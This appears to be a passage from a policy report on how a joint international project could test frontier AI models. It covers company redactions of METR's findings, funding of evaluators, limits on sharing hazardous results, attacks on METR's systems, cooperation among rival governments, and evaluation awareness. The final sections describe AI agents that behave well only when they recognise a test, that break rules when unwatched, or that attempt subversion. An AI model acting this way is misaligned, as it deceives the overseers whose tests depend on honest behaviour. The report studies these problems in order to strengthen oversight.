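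A dispute over METR's work at Anthropic shows what these conditions mean for governments. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October terms. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its overall conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on the missing material.

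Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and technology committee of the UK House of Commons, asked for the full report. On 4 December, Anthropic's Pip White refused, saying the information could help other AI developers. White (2026) accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Members of a joint project could not check their own forecasts if redactions hid the measured rates from them. Before signing, they would have to agree that every member's technical experts could see the complete results and that the company could redact only the public version. A company worried about its trade secrets might refuse, or accept only a few members.

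The project could therefore begin with models that anyone can download. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, and the network used such models in its own exercises. Tests on these models would show whether a prediction method works at all, but not whether it works on the strongest unreleased models, where a wrong prediction could do the most harm.

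For those models, a company could act as a fourth host, as Framatome did at PKL. The regulators in the PKL projects paid for a share of the tests and received the measurements, whereas AI evaluators now depend on what each company agrees to give them. For example, OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access.

Public money would at least make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least USD 1 billion in this work over five years. The example project's EUR 3 million a year is less than 1 percent of their combined annual spending, so governments could easily afford it. METR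 and Transluce avoid the conflict of interest instead by taking no payment from the companies for their assessments, though they accept free use of the models.

### Results that could help attackers

Some AI evaluation results are more dangerous to share than reactor test data. A log of an agent breaking into a network gives a criminal instructions, while a report on how water drains from a cooling circuit is of little use to one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive security information, which could leak to the partners in a joint effort.

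Every extra member would add people and computers that might leak information. Attackers already target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key from METR and used it to run up charges on publicly available models. In May they probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an address that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

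The example project limits the danger by keeping the riskiest material at the host's site. Members receive the measured rates and can check the host's work in person, but they cannot take the attack logs or biology results away from the site. A graded system could cover material that falls between these two categories. METR already sorts its information into six levels, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026).

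The drawback of these precautions is that an expert who can read the logs only during a visit will find fewer faults like those that several institutes uncovered in the network's third exercise. For the most dangerous subjects, two governments that already share secrets would probably do better to work without the other members, who could still ask them to publish how well their forecasts had matched their results.

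### Governments that compete

Russian and Chinese organisations took part in the PKL and ATLAS projects alongside American and French ones. This was possible partly because they all gained from safer reactors and gave away little by sharing the data. Such cooperation is harder in AI, because some safety techniques also make models more capable, and a member could plant a hidden weakness in software that the partners build together. Work on geopolitical rivals describes both risks.

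Rivals have nevertheless tested together on more sensitive subjects. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment to develop and try out seismic methods for measuring underground nuclear explosions, which they needed to check compliance with a treaty limiting the size of such tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses this case to argue that competitors can cooperate on ways of verifying each other's conduct, since they all benefit from a common standard.

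The subject of the tests therefore matters more than the list of members. Test 3 in the example checks whether an agent obeys a rule when nobody is watching, and the result would give a government little advantage over its rivals. Tests 1 and 2 concern hacking and biology, the subjects on which governments are most secretive. A first project among existing members of the network, none of which is Russia or China, could include all six tests. A later one with a wider membership could keep only tests like 3, 4 and 5. Each project would need its own software, or at least a way for every member to inspect the shared code. Separate agreements would also limit the damage if relations broke down, as they did in ETHARINUS.

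### Models that notice a test

Unlike the water in a test loop, a model may act differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the reasons why tests on a finished model are not enough. Apollo Research also reports that, in its earlier work with OpenAI, models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

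This is the most serious objection, because it threatens the step from test results to behaviour in use, which the project exists to check. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, evaluators will wrongly predict good behaviour in use. The distortions of a small test loop are easier to deal with, because engineers know that a narrow pipe loses too much heat and can calculate the excess.

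Test 3 varies the agent's awareness of being tested, as the PKL team varied the size of a break. If the agent breaks the rule less often when it is given hints that it is being tested, members know that awareness matters for this model and roughly how much. But the agent may also notice the test in the runs without hints, because the company has no history or its colleagues never reply. The measured difference would then be too small.

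The counterpart test cannot reveal that an agent has recognized both tests as simulations, because the agent will behave equally well in both and the two hosts will measure the same wrong rate. Loop researchers had the same problem in the ROCOM benchmark, where all the codes shared an error that only comparison with a measurement exposed.

An AI test would have to be compared with real use, and only the company has those records. The members could submit their forecasts for the blocked-folder task, and evaluators already embedded in the company could then count how often its agents had broken a comparable rule in everyday internal work. The evaluators would share the rate and keep the records confidential. OpenAI's current terms would prevent this for its newest systems, at least in public, because they bar Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. Internal use also differs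 from customer use, because company staff watch their agents and write the rules.

Even then, rare misconduct would be hard to count, since the evaluators would have to notice it first. One question in Apollo Research's pilot is whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable.
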